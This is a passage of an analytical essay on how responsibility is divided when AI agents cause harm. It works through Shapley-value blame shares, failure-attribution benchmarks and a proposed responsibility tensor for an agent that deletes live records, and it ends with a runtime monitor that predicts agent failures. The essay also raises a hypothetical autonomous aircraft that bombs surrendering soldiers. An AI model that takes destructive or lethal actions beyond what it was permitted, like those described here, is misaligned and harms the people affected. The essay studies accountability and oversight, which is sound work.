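Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies the argument to weapons and defends its fourth step. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. He argues that its programmers aren't responsible if they warned the buyers that it could choose wrong targets, and in any case they no longer determine its choices, much as parents don't determine what their grown children do. The commanding officer could be responsible for a weapon that misses, like an artillery shell, but not for one that really picks its own targets. The machine can't be responsible either, because it can't suffer and so can't be punished. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong, since a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death. Matthias thinks it is unrealistic to give up learning machines, so morality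 and law have to deal with the gap in responsibility.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends the argument to present-day AI agents, over which no user, developer or deployer has complete control. But responsibility should not require complete control, since people are held responsible for what their dogs and employees do without having it.

### Three replies

The argument for a responsibility gap is that the machine cannot be responsible for a harm and the humans had too little knowledge and control to be responsible either. One reply is that humans remain responsible through the way they design and supervise the machine. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a "mirage" because an AI system cannot bear any responsibility, so none can pass to it, and designers, deployers and operators each keep their own. This does not answer the argument, because it does not show that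 the humans had enough knowledge and control.

The reply is stronger when it specifies what they needed to know. Nobody could have predicted which records the agent would delete, but it was easy to predict that an agent with permission to delete might delete the wrong thing, and a backup would have allowed recovery whatever it deleted. Matthias partly concedes this when he writes in a footnote that the maker of the lift might be responsible for selling it without a proper warning. Most of the harms in the database and Hugging Face cases are of this predictable kind, so they are poor examples of a responsibility gap.

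In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke answers Sparrow by spreading responsibility along the military chain of command. This approach is harder to apply to a deployment chain, where the parties are separate companies and none commands the others. Assigning responsibility by supervision also doesn't cover some cases, such as a defect that nobody had seen before.

People can also agree to take responsibility. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose a "blank check", in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machine does. This removes much of the unfairness that worried Sparrow, because that person has agreed to it. Similarly, Lima and Cha note that Volvo promised to accept full liability for its self-driving cars. But companies don't have to make such promises, and the standard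 contracts for AI agents mostly do the opposite. Agreeing to pay for harm also doesn't make someone guilty of it.

Finally, some gaps may be acceptable. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, defends this view and also argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap at all. Gaps also occur without intelligent machines. In an example from Braham and van Hees, two friends arrange to meet but forget to say where, and each goes to a different one of two equally likely places. Neither is responsible for the missed meeting, because neither had a better option. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who loses a remotely controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the cost, as it does for other blameless accidents through taxes and insurance.

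This reply works well for blame but badly for compensation, because the customer can do without someone to blame but still needs the 1 million dollars. Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their coverage. Companies may also describe ordinary carelessness as a responsibility gap. Matthias, who identified the gap, later told The Irish Times (2023) that closing it means tackling companies like Google and Apple, which suggests that he did not want it to excuse them.

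*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) suggests borrowing from maritime law for agents with no identifiable owner. Under maritime law, a court can seize and sell a ship to pay for harm it caused, and a court could similarly seize an agent's funds. This would help a victim only if the agent had funds, and it would be pointless in the database case, where everybody knows who the companies are.

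### One quantity or several?

The six grounds are not different ways of measuring one thing, because they rank the parties in substantially different orders in the database case. The deployer had the most control, the developer has the most money, and the volunteer made a real contribution but earned no profit.

A consequentialist could answer that all six matter only because they help to reduce harm. Foresight and control would count because liability can only influence people who are able to act differently, and wealth would count because bankrupt firms ignore large fines. This would put all six on a single scale, but only a consequentialist would accept it. Someone who believes in desert would refuse to blame an innocent party even if blaming it prevented accidents, and Doorn concludes that the demands of the three perspectives cannot be reduced to one criterion.

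The parties may not even be responsible for the same thing. Braham and van Hees prove that if no single person can dictate the outcome, a decision procedure that ensures someone is responsible for every harm must allow responsibility to fragment, so that different people answer for different features of the outcome. The developer might answer for the agent deleting live records, and the deployer for the loss being permanent, since it kept no backup, in which case their responsibilities are not shares of a single total.

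Combining the reasons in a weighted sum is itself open to dispute. Under Doorn's five conditions of blame, all of which must hold, a party that could not have known of the danger deserves no blame, even if it meets the other four. A weighted sum would still give that party points for those four.

Suppose the parties agree to add the grounds together anyway, and to consider only the developer and the deployer. The deployer's share is 80 per cent based on control and 10 per cent based on ability to pay. If both grounds count equally, the deployer owes 450,000 dollars. If control counts three times as much as ability to pay, the deployer owes 625,000. No fact about the deletion can show which weighting is right, because how significant each ground is depends on values. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes a scoring system of this type, in which the weights stand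 for the "relative significance" of each dimension.

The choice of weights does not always change which party bears the most responsibility. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI held three places in the deployment chain and is very rich. It probably ranks above JFrog and Modal's customer on all six grounds, so any set of weights would give it the largest share. The weights would still determine how much responsibility the others bear.

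## Can each party's causal share be calculated without a value choice?

Of the six grounds for giving one party more responsibility than another, causing the harm looks the easiest to measure. People who disagree about how much profit should count might still agree on what would have happened if the tool maker had added a confirmation step. If they could turn such judgments into a number for each party, at least part of the division of responsibility would rest on facts alone.

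### Removing one party at a time

An investigator can try to calculate a party's causal share with the counterfactual test, which removes that party's conduct, leaves everything else as it was, and measures how far the probability of the harm falls. Suppose an agent deletes live records in 5 per cent of tidying jobs, but would do so in only 1 per cent if its model had no flaw. The flaw then contributes 4 percentage points. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021) points out that a cause must also come before its effect. If a flaw makes a deletion more likely, a deletion also makes it more likely that there was a flaw, so the probabilities alone don't show which one caused the other.

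To apply the test to the database case, we assume that the model had a flaw that made it mistake live records for duplicates. The agent could delete records through the tool's delete command or through a direct login from the deployer. The tool maker had put no check on the command, and the deployer had put none on the login. If a check had blocked one route, the agent would have taken the other. The deletion therefore required the flaw in the developer's model but only one of the two missing checks. The user's instruction was sensible, so we leave the user out for now.

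Without the developer's flaw, the agent would have deleted no live records, so the developer's contribution is 1. If the deployer's check had been in place, the agent would have used the tool's command and the records would still have been lost, so the deployer's contribution is 0. The tool maker's contribution is 0 for the same reason. Both companies were careless, but each gets a 0 because the other's carelessness, combined with the developer's flaw, was enough to cause the loss.

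The test can also overcount. If the agent had only one route and either check would have blocked it, removing any one of the three failures would have saved the records. Each of the three companies would then score 1 and answer for the whole loss.

Larger groups have the same problem. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen on a lake where the fish die out if at least 10 fishermen overfish. Each expects at least 10 others to overfish, and overfishes too. None of them could have changed much alone, so each gets almost no blame when judged individually, although together they wiped out the fish.

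### Averaging over every order

Friedenberg and Halpern's remedy is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation. The calculation starts by assuming that all three companies did their jobs properly, then switches them one at a time to what they actually did. In each possible order, one company's switch causes the deletion.

| Order of switching | Whose switch causes the deletion |
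|---|---|
| Developer, deployer, tool maker | Deployer |
| Developer, tool maker, deployer | Tool maker |
| Deployer, developer, tool maker | Developer |
| Deployer, tool maker, developer | Developer |
| Tool maker, developer, deployer | Developer |
| Tool maker, deployer, developer | Developer |

A party's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders. The developer gets 4/6, or 2/3, and the other two get 1/6 each. Of the $1 million, the developer would owe about $667,000 and the two careless companies about $167,000 each.

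With more parties, it is easier to work with groups than to list every order. Let v(S) be the probability of harm if only the parties in group S behave as they really did. With n parties, the share of party i is the sum, over all groups S that exclude i, of

|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

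The calculation ignores which route the agent took, even if the log shows that it used the delete command and not the deployer's login. Baier and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock hits it first. Billy's responsibility is 0 under one well-known definition, but he and Suzy each have 1/2 under a definition based on the Shapley value. Baier and colleagues see reason to favour equal shares, because the two acted in the same way on the same information. Someone who thinks people should answer for the damage they actually do will prefer 0, and even a complete record of the throws would not settle this disagreement.

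### What the axioms assume

Friedenberg and Halpern justify the Shapley value by three axioms, or basic requirements. The economist Peyton Young proved in 1985 that no other rule satisfies all three, so anyone who accepts them must accept the resulting shares. But each axiom contains a view about fairness.

The efficiency axiom requires the members' blame to add up to the blame of the whole group, which assumes that blame can always be fully divided among them. Friedenberg and Halpern mention the philosopher Cooper, who compared a group's fault to the taste of a stew, which comes from the combination of ingredients and not from any one of them. Cooper would probably reject the axiom. So would someone who believes in residual institutional responsibility, the part that no single party bears and that falls to regulators, standards bodies or similar institutions.

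Symmetry requires that two parties with the same causal role and the same costs get equal shares of blame, even if one is a volunteer and the other made a large profit from the agent. Anyone who thinks profit or wealth should count will want to treat them differently.

Under strong monotonicity, a party that adds at least as much to the blame of every possible group in one case as in another must get at least as much blame itself in the first case. Its share therefore depends only on what its own conduct adds. A tool maker that omitted the check out of malice adds no more than one that forgot it, so both get the same share, though many people who believe in desert would object.

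Even someone who accepts all three axioms has to supply more than the facts. Friedenberg and Halpern reduce blame when the better course was expensive. For a single party, their formula is

blame = fall in probability × (N − extra cost) / N,

where N determines how far cost excuses. Suppose a repair costing 300,000 dollars would have cut the probability of harm by half. If N is 1 million, the developer's blame is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. If N is 400,000, it is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. No experiment can reveal the right N.

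The probabilities also depend on whose beliefs the investigator uses. In another of Friedenberg and Halpern's examples, five members of a committee of seven vote against a useful bill, which fails. One of the five has a degree of blame of 0.073 if she thought each colleague had a 60 per cent chance of voting for the bill, but 0.125 if she thought the chance was 40 per cent, because her support then seemed more necessary. Friedenberg and Halpern leave open whether to use the member's own beliefs or the ones society thinks she should have had.

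### Rival rules

Other rules for dividing blame start from different axioms. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compared five of them for teams whose decisions fall short of the best joint result. Four of the rules give these results in the database case:

| Rule | Developer | Deployer | Tool maker | Total |
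|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one party at a time | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Average participation | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.71 |

The Banzhaf index averages over the possible groups of other parties instead of over orders. The developer's switch causes the deletion in three of the four groups it could join, and each other company's switch does so in one of four. These shares add up to more than the whole, so the companies would owe 1.25 million dollars for a loss of 1 million.

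Triantafyllou and colleagues' own rule, average participation, takes the harm each group could have prevented by acting well and divides it equally among the members who can make a difference. Five of the seven possible groups here could have saved the records, so the companies together bear only 5/7 of the blame. If the shares determined compensation, the customer would still lose about 286,000 dollars.

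Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule for dividing blame can meet all four of these conditions: it distributes all the blame, treats equal contributors equally, gives nothing to those who contribute nothing, and never gives a party more blame for doing better while everyone else's conduct stays the same. The Shapley value fails the last condition. In one of their simulations, one decision-maker steers across a grid and another can override it but incurs a penalty for doing so. The second does best when it correctly predicts the first one's mistakes, but the Shapley value did not give it the least blame in that case. This is because the Shapley value is also based on cases where the first one steers well, and there the overrides would incur the penalty needlessly. By the same logic, a deployer that rightly distrusts its model and pays for extra checks could get more blame than one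 that runs no extra checks.

They conclude that there is "no single best choice". They also find a tradeoff when the evidence about a party's conduct is incomplete. A rule can ensure that the party never gets more blame than it would with full evidence. This protects the innocent, but the total blame shrinks as uncertainty grows, which would give companies that hold most of the evidence another reason to keep it secret.

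Two papers from May 2026 extend these methods. Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, apply the Shapley value when chance also plays a part. Two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. If they had braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6, and they would have crashed only if both failed. The probability of a crash is therefore

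- 1 if neither brakes;
- 0.6 if only the second brakes;
- 0.2 if only the first brakes;
- 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 if both brake.

By not braking, the first car adds 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 if the second car brakes and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 if it does not. The first car's share is the average, 0.64. The same calculation gives the second car a share of 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88 because the remaining 0.12 would be there even if both cars braked.

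The car with the better brakes bears more responsibility because it could have done more. But if the second car had no working brakes at all, its share would fall to 0 and the first car's would be 0.8. To avoid rewarding neglect, the investigator would have to count the failure to maintain the brakes as part of the second car's conduct, and the formula does not determine how far back the investigator should look.

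*Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (Gudmundsson, Hougaard and colleagues, 2026) studies networks of firms in which one firm has to cancel a contract, which forces the other party to cancel another, and so on. Suppose the first firm can cancel either a delivery worth 1.1 million dollars, with no further effects, or one worth 1 million that sets off nine more losses of 1 million each. If it pays only for the loss it causes directly, it will cancel the second delivery, and the losses will total 10 million.

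Gudmundsson and colleagues look for rules that lead firms to choose the cheapest chain. The rules must also depend only on actual losses, prevent any two firms from gaining by collusion, and scale with the size of the losses. They prove that a rule can meet these requirements only if each firm pays a fixed fraction of every loss. A firm that has any choice in the network must therefore pay something even when the loss bypasses it, whereas Mu and Najib's method would give it a share of 0. A fixed fraction gives firms better incentives, but a share of 0 seems fairer to a firm that had nothing to do with the loss. The proof also leaves the size of the fractions largely open, and Gudmundsson and colleagues allow "normative considerations" to influence them.

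### What engineers can measure

All these calculations assume that someone knows what would have happened otherwise. Because losses that never occurred are "inherently unverifiable", Gudmundsson and colleagues exclude them from their rules. Engineers are more hopeful about software because they can read an agent's logs and often rerun the agent.

Several benchmarks test how well AI can find the cause of a failure in a system of cooperating agents. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the two usual measures, agent accuracy (how often a method names the right agent) and step accuracy (how often it finds the exact step). For systems designed by people, the method in *FALAT* (2026) named the right agent in 73 per cent of failures on the Who&When benchmark, but the right step in only 29 per cent. For systems assembled by an algorithm,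 the figures were 68 and 46 per cent. Newer models have since overtaken those used in *FALAT*, so today's scores are probably higher.

Accuracy also depends on the traces a mistake leaves. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), accuracy was 53 per cent for agents that process data, whose scripts fail visibly, but 22 per cent for agents that use the web. A deleted record would probably be among the easier cases.

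But identifying the agent that failed does not establish which company caused the harm. All the agents in a system may run on one developer's model, and an agent's bad step may follow from the deployer's instructions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a wrong permission or a broken dependency can make a correct action look like a mistake, and recommends leaving the verdict unresolved when the evidence fits several causes. Automated judges can also be biased. *Verifying the Verifiers* tested several models as judges and found that the weaker ones too often blamed an agent's failure on defects in the task. In a dispute over the database, such a judge might favour the developer over whoever set the task.

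The benchmarks' own answers are uncertain too. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked three experts to mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16 per cent were marked by all three, and 56 per cent were marked by just one. The experts disagreed partly because they had different ideas of how the agents should have proceeded. For example, one might expect an agent to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

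Other projects report much better agreement. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement between annotators was 0.89 in *AgentRx* (2026) and 0.93 in *Verifying the Verifiers*. The second project used a fixed list of failure types, which probably helped. If so, experts can agree on who made the mistake once somebody has decided what counts as a mistake.

Conventions can also hide disagreement. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that correcting any one of several steps may be enough to make a failed run succeed, and that benchmarks then choose the earliest of those steps. This convention is convenient for programmers, but applying it to a deployment chain would tend to put the blame on whoever acted first.

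Most of these methods read a finished log, so they cannot separate a cause from something that merely happened alongside it. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that investigators should restore the agent to a moment before the failure, change one thing in the history it sees, and let it continue. A 2026 benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, uses a related method to create 12,326 failures with known causes, by replaying a successful run up to some point and then inserting a mistake.

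It is hard to restore an earlier state exactly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and continued each with a fixed program in place of an AI model. When tools failed 20 per cent of the time, the restored copies agreed with one another in all 24 cases but differed from the original run in 20 of them. The saved states left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and once that was saved too, all 24 matched the original run. The final grades never differed, so the error might not matter for every purpose, but an investigator who only compared the copies would have missed it.

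Small contributions also take many runs to measure, because outcomes vary by chance. If the flaw raises the probability of deletion from 1 to 5 per cent, 100 runs of each version would typically give an estimated increase of 4 percentage points, plus or minus almost 5. With 1,000 runs of each, the margin would be about 1.5 points. Investigators can make this comparison only if someone has a version of the model without the flaw.

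### Three choices that remain

Even with better measurements, anyone who calculates each party's causal share has to decide who counts as a party, what each party should have done instead, and which axioms the shares must satisfy. This is true whether the calculation is for a court or for the responsibility tensor that Hu and colleagues proposed in May 2026.

The choice of which parties to include can affect the shares more than anything the parties did. If the calculation includes the user, the deletion requires the user's instruction, the developer's flaw and at least one missing check. The Shapley value then gives the user and the developer 5/12 each, and the deployer and the tool maker 1/12 each. The developer owes 250,000 dollars less than before, and a user who did nothing wrong owes about 417,000. Company structure also affects the shares. Without the user in the calculation, the deployer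 and the tool maker together owe about 333,000 dollars as separate companies. If they merged and the investigator treated the two missing checks as one company's conduct, they would owe 500,000.

One way to avoid assigning the user a share is to replace each party's conduct in the calculation with what it should have done. The user should have given a sensible instruction and did, so nothing changes and the user's share is 0. But this method requires judging everyone's conduct before the calculation begins, and the developer's conduct is harder to judge. Suppose its model deletes live records in 5 per cent of jobs, a typical competitor's in 4 per cent and the best available model in 1 per cent. The developer's contribution can be correctly calculated as 1 percentage point compared with the typical model, 4 compared with the best, or 5 compared with using no agent at all.

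The choice of axioms determines who bears the costs of imperfect rules. A victim has reason to insist that the shares add up to the whole loss, while a company that fears paying for others' mistakes may prefer a rule that leaves some of the loss unassigned. The developer's bill in the database case differs by about $333,000 between the Shapley value and average participation.

Facts can change the amounts owed just as much. If it turned out that the agent had only one route to the records and that either check would have blocked it, the Shapley value would give each of the three companies a third. The developer would then owe 333,000 dollars instead of 667,000, without any change in anyone's view of fairness.

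## How does the responsibility tensor turn weights into shares?

A causal calculation leaves out many of the reasons people give for holding one party more responsible than another, such as ignoring a regulation or failing to meet a professional standard. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu et al.) proposes combining these reasons with causal evidence by adding up weighted scores.

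The responsibility tensor is the table of scores, or entries. A tensor is a table that can have more than two directions, and this one has three: party, harm and dimension. For a single harm, it becomes an ordinary table with a row for each party and a column for each dimension.

Several of the same computer scientists argued earlier that responsibility in systems of cooperating agents needs both human values and verifiable evidence (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025, *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment*). In the tensor, the evidence goes mainly into the entries and the values mainly into the weights, although filling in the entries also takes considerable judgement.

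### Cause and foresight

The evidence begins with each party's causal contribution, which Hu and colleagues define as

probability of the harm as things happened − probability of the harm without the party's relevant decisions.

This is the test of removing one party at a time, but with the party's role kept in place. To find the deployer's contribution, an investigator should imagine that someone still ran the agent, but without the deployer's questionable decisions, such as skipping the backup. If the investigator removed the deployer entirely, nobody would have run the agent at all. The investigator still has to choose what the deployer should have decided instead, and a careless company still scores 0 if another company's carelessness would have been enough to cause the harm.

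Hu and colleagues call causal contribution a "theoretical anchor" and do not expect anyone to observe it directly. Investigators would estimate it from logs, records of tool use, permissions, and reruns with one thing changed. Hu and colleagues call such records provenance, and want companies to design systems that produce them before anything goes wrong. They also want someone to test every combination of components that might operate together, because tools that are safe separately can do harm in combination. Twenty tools can form about a million combinations, so a volunteer tool maker could hardly afford to test them all. Hu and colleagues consider the objection that such requirements favour rich companies and slow everyone down, and reply that a lack of trust is what really holds agents back.

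The records are about components, such as a model or a tool, so another list assigns each component to the party that "developed, deployed, or maintained" it. In a deployment chain, these are often different parties. In the database case, the model could be listed under both the developer and the deployer. Attributing the model's flaw to both companies counts it twice, but attributing it to only one requires someone to decide which company is responsible, and that may be what they are arguing about.

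A party's responsibility also depends on what it could have foreseen, judged by what a reasonably informed party in its role would have expected. A developer therefore can't plead ignorance if it skipped tests that a reasonable developer would have run. Users get more protection, because a user can count as having foreseen a harm only if someone gave them meaningful information about the risk beforehand, and the rules should not require more technical knowledge than a reasonable user has.

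The foreseeability test only allows a yes or no answer, so a developer whose model failed half its trials and one that should have suspected a rare fault both count as having foreseen the harm. The answer also depends on how the investigator describes the harm, because a developer can easily foresee that an agent will delete some wrong record, but rarely the exact mistake behind it.

### Three conditions on the shares

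Hu and colleagues require the shares to meet three conditions.

1. **Proportionality.** A party's share is proportional to its causal contribution if it could have foreseen the harm, and 0 if it could not.
2. **Completeness.** The shares of all parties, plus the residual institutional responsibility, add up to 1.
3. **Non-evasion.** A party that made the harm more likely and could have foreseen it gets a share above 0, however complicated the system was.

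Institutions bear the residual if they had the authority and capacity to deal with the problem, for example through certification or a compensation scheme, but failed to. If no institution had that authority, the residual still exists as a number but nobody bears it, which looks very much like a responsibility gap.

Suppose the developer's flaw raised the probability of the loss by 40 percentage points, the deployer's missing backup by 20 and the tool maker's missing check by 10. The tool maker could not have foreseen the harm, and the user contributed nothing. By proportionality, the developer's share must be twice the deployer's, and the tool maker's must be 0.

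The conditions do not determine how large these shares are. The developer could bear 0.6 and the deployer 0.3, leaving a residual of 0.1, but shares of 0.2 and 0.1 with a residual of 0.7 would also satisfy all three conditions. The customer would recover 900,000 dollars from the companies in the first case and 300,000 in the second. Hu and colleagues write that completeness makes proportionality precise. But they define the residual as whatever the parties do not bear, which leaves a single equation to determine both the parties' total share and the residual.

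### The eight dimensions

Hu and colleagues name eight dimensions drawn from earlier writing on responsible AI, and they consider the list representative rather than exhaustive. For each dimension, they describe a problem that better records would help solve.

| Dimension | The problem behind it |
|---|---|
| Law | Courts need to identify whose contribution caused the harm |
| Morality | So many parties contribute that none seems blameworthy enough |
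| Standards | Without agreed criteria, each party defines responsible deployment for itself |
| Regulation | Testing combinations of tools benefits everyone but costs the company that does it, so companies may not bother unless they must |
| Ethics and Values (two dimensions) | Some harms build up slowly, such as small biases that add up across a population |
| Practice | Some failures appear only when the components work together |
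| Professionalism | Professionals, such as doctors, may not hand over certain decisions to a machine |

These descriptions explain why each dimension matters but not how to score it. Two investigators could agree that a deployer fell short on Practice and still have no way to choose between 0.4 and 0.6. Some dimensions also overlap. A breach of a data protection rule would presumably count under both Law and Regulation, and Hu and colleagues discuss Ethics and Values together.

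### Two sets of weights for the database case

Suppose the parties in the database case agree to use only three dimensions. The developer skipped tests that industry standards recommend, the tool maker left out a confirmation step that is common practice, and the deployer broke a regulation by running the agent on live records without a backup. In this version, the deployer had warned the user about deletions, and the user skipped an approval that the same regulation required. The investigators give them these invented entries:

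| Party | Standards | Practice | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Deployer | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Tool maker | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| User | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

To get a party's share, multiply each of its entries by the weight of the dimension and add the results. With a weight of 0.6 for Standards and 0.2 for each of the others, the developer's share is

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.36.

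If Regulation gets the weight of 0.6 instead, and Standards and Practice get 0.2 each, the developer's share falls to 0.20. These are the results for everyone, with the amounts they would owe on a loss of 1 million dollars:

| Party | Share if Standards weighs 0.6 | Amount owed | Share if Regulation weighs 0.6 | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.36 | $360,000 | 0.20 | $200,000 |
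| Deployer | 0.30 | $300,000 | 0.46 | $460,000 |
| Tool maker | 0.22 | $220,000 | 0.18 | $180,000 |
| User | 0.02 | $20,000 | 0.06 | $60,000 |
| Residual | 0.10 | $100,000 | 0.10 | $100,000 |

With the same facts and entries, the largest share moves from the developer to the deployer when the most weight moves from Standards to Regulation. The user's share triples. With Practice's weight held at 0.2, the developer and the deployer bear equal shares when Standards has a weight of 0.525. Each percentage point of weight that moves from Standards to Regulation saves the developer 4,000 dollars and costs the deployer the same amount.

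Whatever the weights, a party's share lies between its lowest and highest entries, because the weights add up to 1. In this example, the user owes at most 100,000 dollars, and the developer owes between 100,000 and 500,000 dollars. Parties that agree on the entries have therefore settled part of their dispute, even if they can't agree on the weights.

The choice of dimensions can have the same effect as a change in weights. With equal weights on the three dimensions, the deployer's share is 0.367. Suppose the investigators add Law as a fourth dimension, copy its entries from Regulation because the same breaches count under both, and again weight every dimension equally. Counting the deployer's breach twice in this way raises its share to 0.425, so the deployer owes about 58,000 dollars more.

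Hu and colleagues want the parties to record the weights and each party's obligations before deployment, and argue that this would make disagreements about values visible. They leave open how to choose the weights. They suggest that data could help update them as evidence of harm accumulates, and refer to precedents from "safety-critical domains". The two works they cite, *FreeMatch* and *Conformal Risk Control*, are about adjusting thresholds in machine learning. Engineers can adjust a threshold until a measured error is low enough, but this wouldn't work for the weights because nobody can measure an error in how much Standards counts compared with Regulation.

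### Why free weights conflict with proportionality

The tensor's weights can also produce shares that violate the proportionality condition. Suppose again that the developer contributed 40 percentage points to the probability of the loss and the deployer 20, and that both could have foreseen the loss. Proportionality requires the developer's share to be twice the deployer's. But in the table of results, the developer's share is 1.2 times the deployer's if Standards has a weight of 0.6, and less than half the deployer's if Regulation has that weight.

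Some weights produce the required ratio, but they all put more than 0.8 on Standards. Anyone who chose weights to get that ratio would be letting the causal estimate determine them, regardless of how important they thought standards were. The same weights would also have to produce the right ratios for the tool maker and the user.

The investigators could instead choose entries that satisfy proportionality whatever the weights are. The developer's entry would then have to be twice the deployer's on every dimension. Suppose the only dimensions are Standards and Regulation, the developer's entries are 0.4 and 0.6, the deployer's are 0.2 and 0.3, and institutions bear the rest. If the two dimensions count equally, the developer's share is 0.50 and the deployer's is 0.25. If Regulation has a weight of 0.9, their shares are 0.58 and 0.29. The institutions' share falls from 0.25 to 0.13, but the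 developer still bears twice as much as the deployer.

The same is true for any number of parties and dimensions. Let c be a party's causal contribution if it could have foreseen the harm, and 0 if it could not. If nearly all the weight is on one dimension, the shares are nearly equal to the entries on that dimension. So if the shares are to be proportional to c for every set of weights, the entries on each dimension must be proportional to c too. Each entry is then c × g, where g depends on the dimension but is the same for every party, and a party's share is

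c × (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₖgₖ).

The part in brackets is the same for every party, so it cancels out when we compare two of them. Either the weights don't affect how the parties divide responsibility, or proportionality fails.

Hu and colleagues do not discuss this conflict. They would probably give up proportionality, because they expect people to negotiate over the weights, and people would have little reason to do so if the weights could not affect the ratio between parties' shares. Causal contribution and foresight could then determine who gets a share, and the dimensions could determine its size. This would keep non-evasion, but a developer whose flaw raised the probability of harm by 40 percentage points could end up with the same share as one whose flaw raised it by 1 point.

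Another solution is to multiply each party's weighted score by its causal contribution and then rescale the results. The developer would then bear 71 per cent of the responsibility it shares with the deployer if Standards had a weight of 0.6, and 47 per cent if Regulation did. Both the facts and the weights would affect the shares, but this formula differs from the one Hu and colleagues propose, and someone would have to justify the multiplication.

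### How the residual can become negative

Each entry must lie between 0 and 1, but the definitions do not limit the total for a dimension. Suppose the investigators judge each company separately and decide that the developer and the deployer both fell far short of industry standards. They raise the developer's entry on Standards to 0.8 and the deployer's to 0.7, and change nothing else. If Standards has a weight of 0.6, the shares are 0.54 for the developer, 0.60 for the deployer, 0.22 for the tool maker and 0.02 for the user. These add up to 1.38, so the residual is −0.38. Together, the parties owe $1.38 million for a $1 million loss.

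Hu and colleagues state that the residual is at least 0, but this does not follow from their definitions. The shares add up to the weighted average of the column totals. For that average to be at most 1 whatever the weights, the entries on each dimension must add up to at most 1.

That extra rule would change the meaning of an entry. For Standards, investigators would have to estimate a party's part of the overall failure rather than how badly that party did, so one company's entry would depend on how the others behaved. Four parties that had all completely ignored a safety standard could average only 0.25, and a company might lower its own entry by showing that someone else had ignored the standard too.

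The investigators could also divide all the shares by 1.38 to make them add up to 1. But if they rescaled the shares in every case, the residual would always be 0 and regulators would never bear any responsibility.

The residual stayed at 0.10 under both sets of weights only because the original entries on each dimension add up to 0.9. Suppose the entries on Regulation added up to 0.5 because regulators had written few rules for agents that can delete records. The residual would be 0.18 if Standards weighed 0.6, and 0.34 if Regulation did. The parties in the deployment chain would together pay 160,000 dollars less under the second set of weights, and the customer would lose that amount unless an institution paid it.

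### What the monitoring experiments measured

Hu and colleagues also report preliminary experiments, which they regard as evidence that causal signals can be estimated while an agent is still running. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitoring method in detail. A language model first writes a program that sorts each step of an agent's log into fixed fields, such as the action, the tool and the result. A small neural network then turns each step into a symbol, and another computes a risk score from the symbols so far. The monitor takes little compute because it needs no language model while the agent is running.

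The researchers trained the monitor on runs labelled only as successes or failures. Its task was to identify moments at most three steps before a run ended in failure. They measured how well its scores ranked these moments above all others. A perfect ranking gets 1, and random guessing gets the proportion of moments that were this close to failure.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Runs | Successful runs | Random guessing | Best language model judge | Best monitor |
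|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Using websites | 4,427 | 7.9% | 0.363 | 0.450 | 0.900 |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service | 10,832 | 66.3% | 0.089 | 0.396 | 0.710 |
| SkillsBench | Coding | 10,951 | 27.5% | 0.092 | 0.101 | 0.533 |
| TerminalBench | Using a command line | 34,397 | 32.2% | 0.070 | 0.127 | 0.557 |

The monitors clearly beat random guessing on every benchmark, so failing runs leave signs that a small model can learn to recognise. They also beat two language models that weren't trained for the task, although stronger language models have appeared since.

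The score of 0.900 on WebArena is less impressive than it looks. Because so few runs succeeded, the monitor rarely had to tell failing runs from successful ones, and mostly had to detect whether a run was nearly over. Huang and colleagues also tested a model given only the current step number and the run's final length, and it scored 0.923. A real monitor does not have the final length in advance, but the result suggests that much of the task was about timing.

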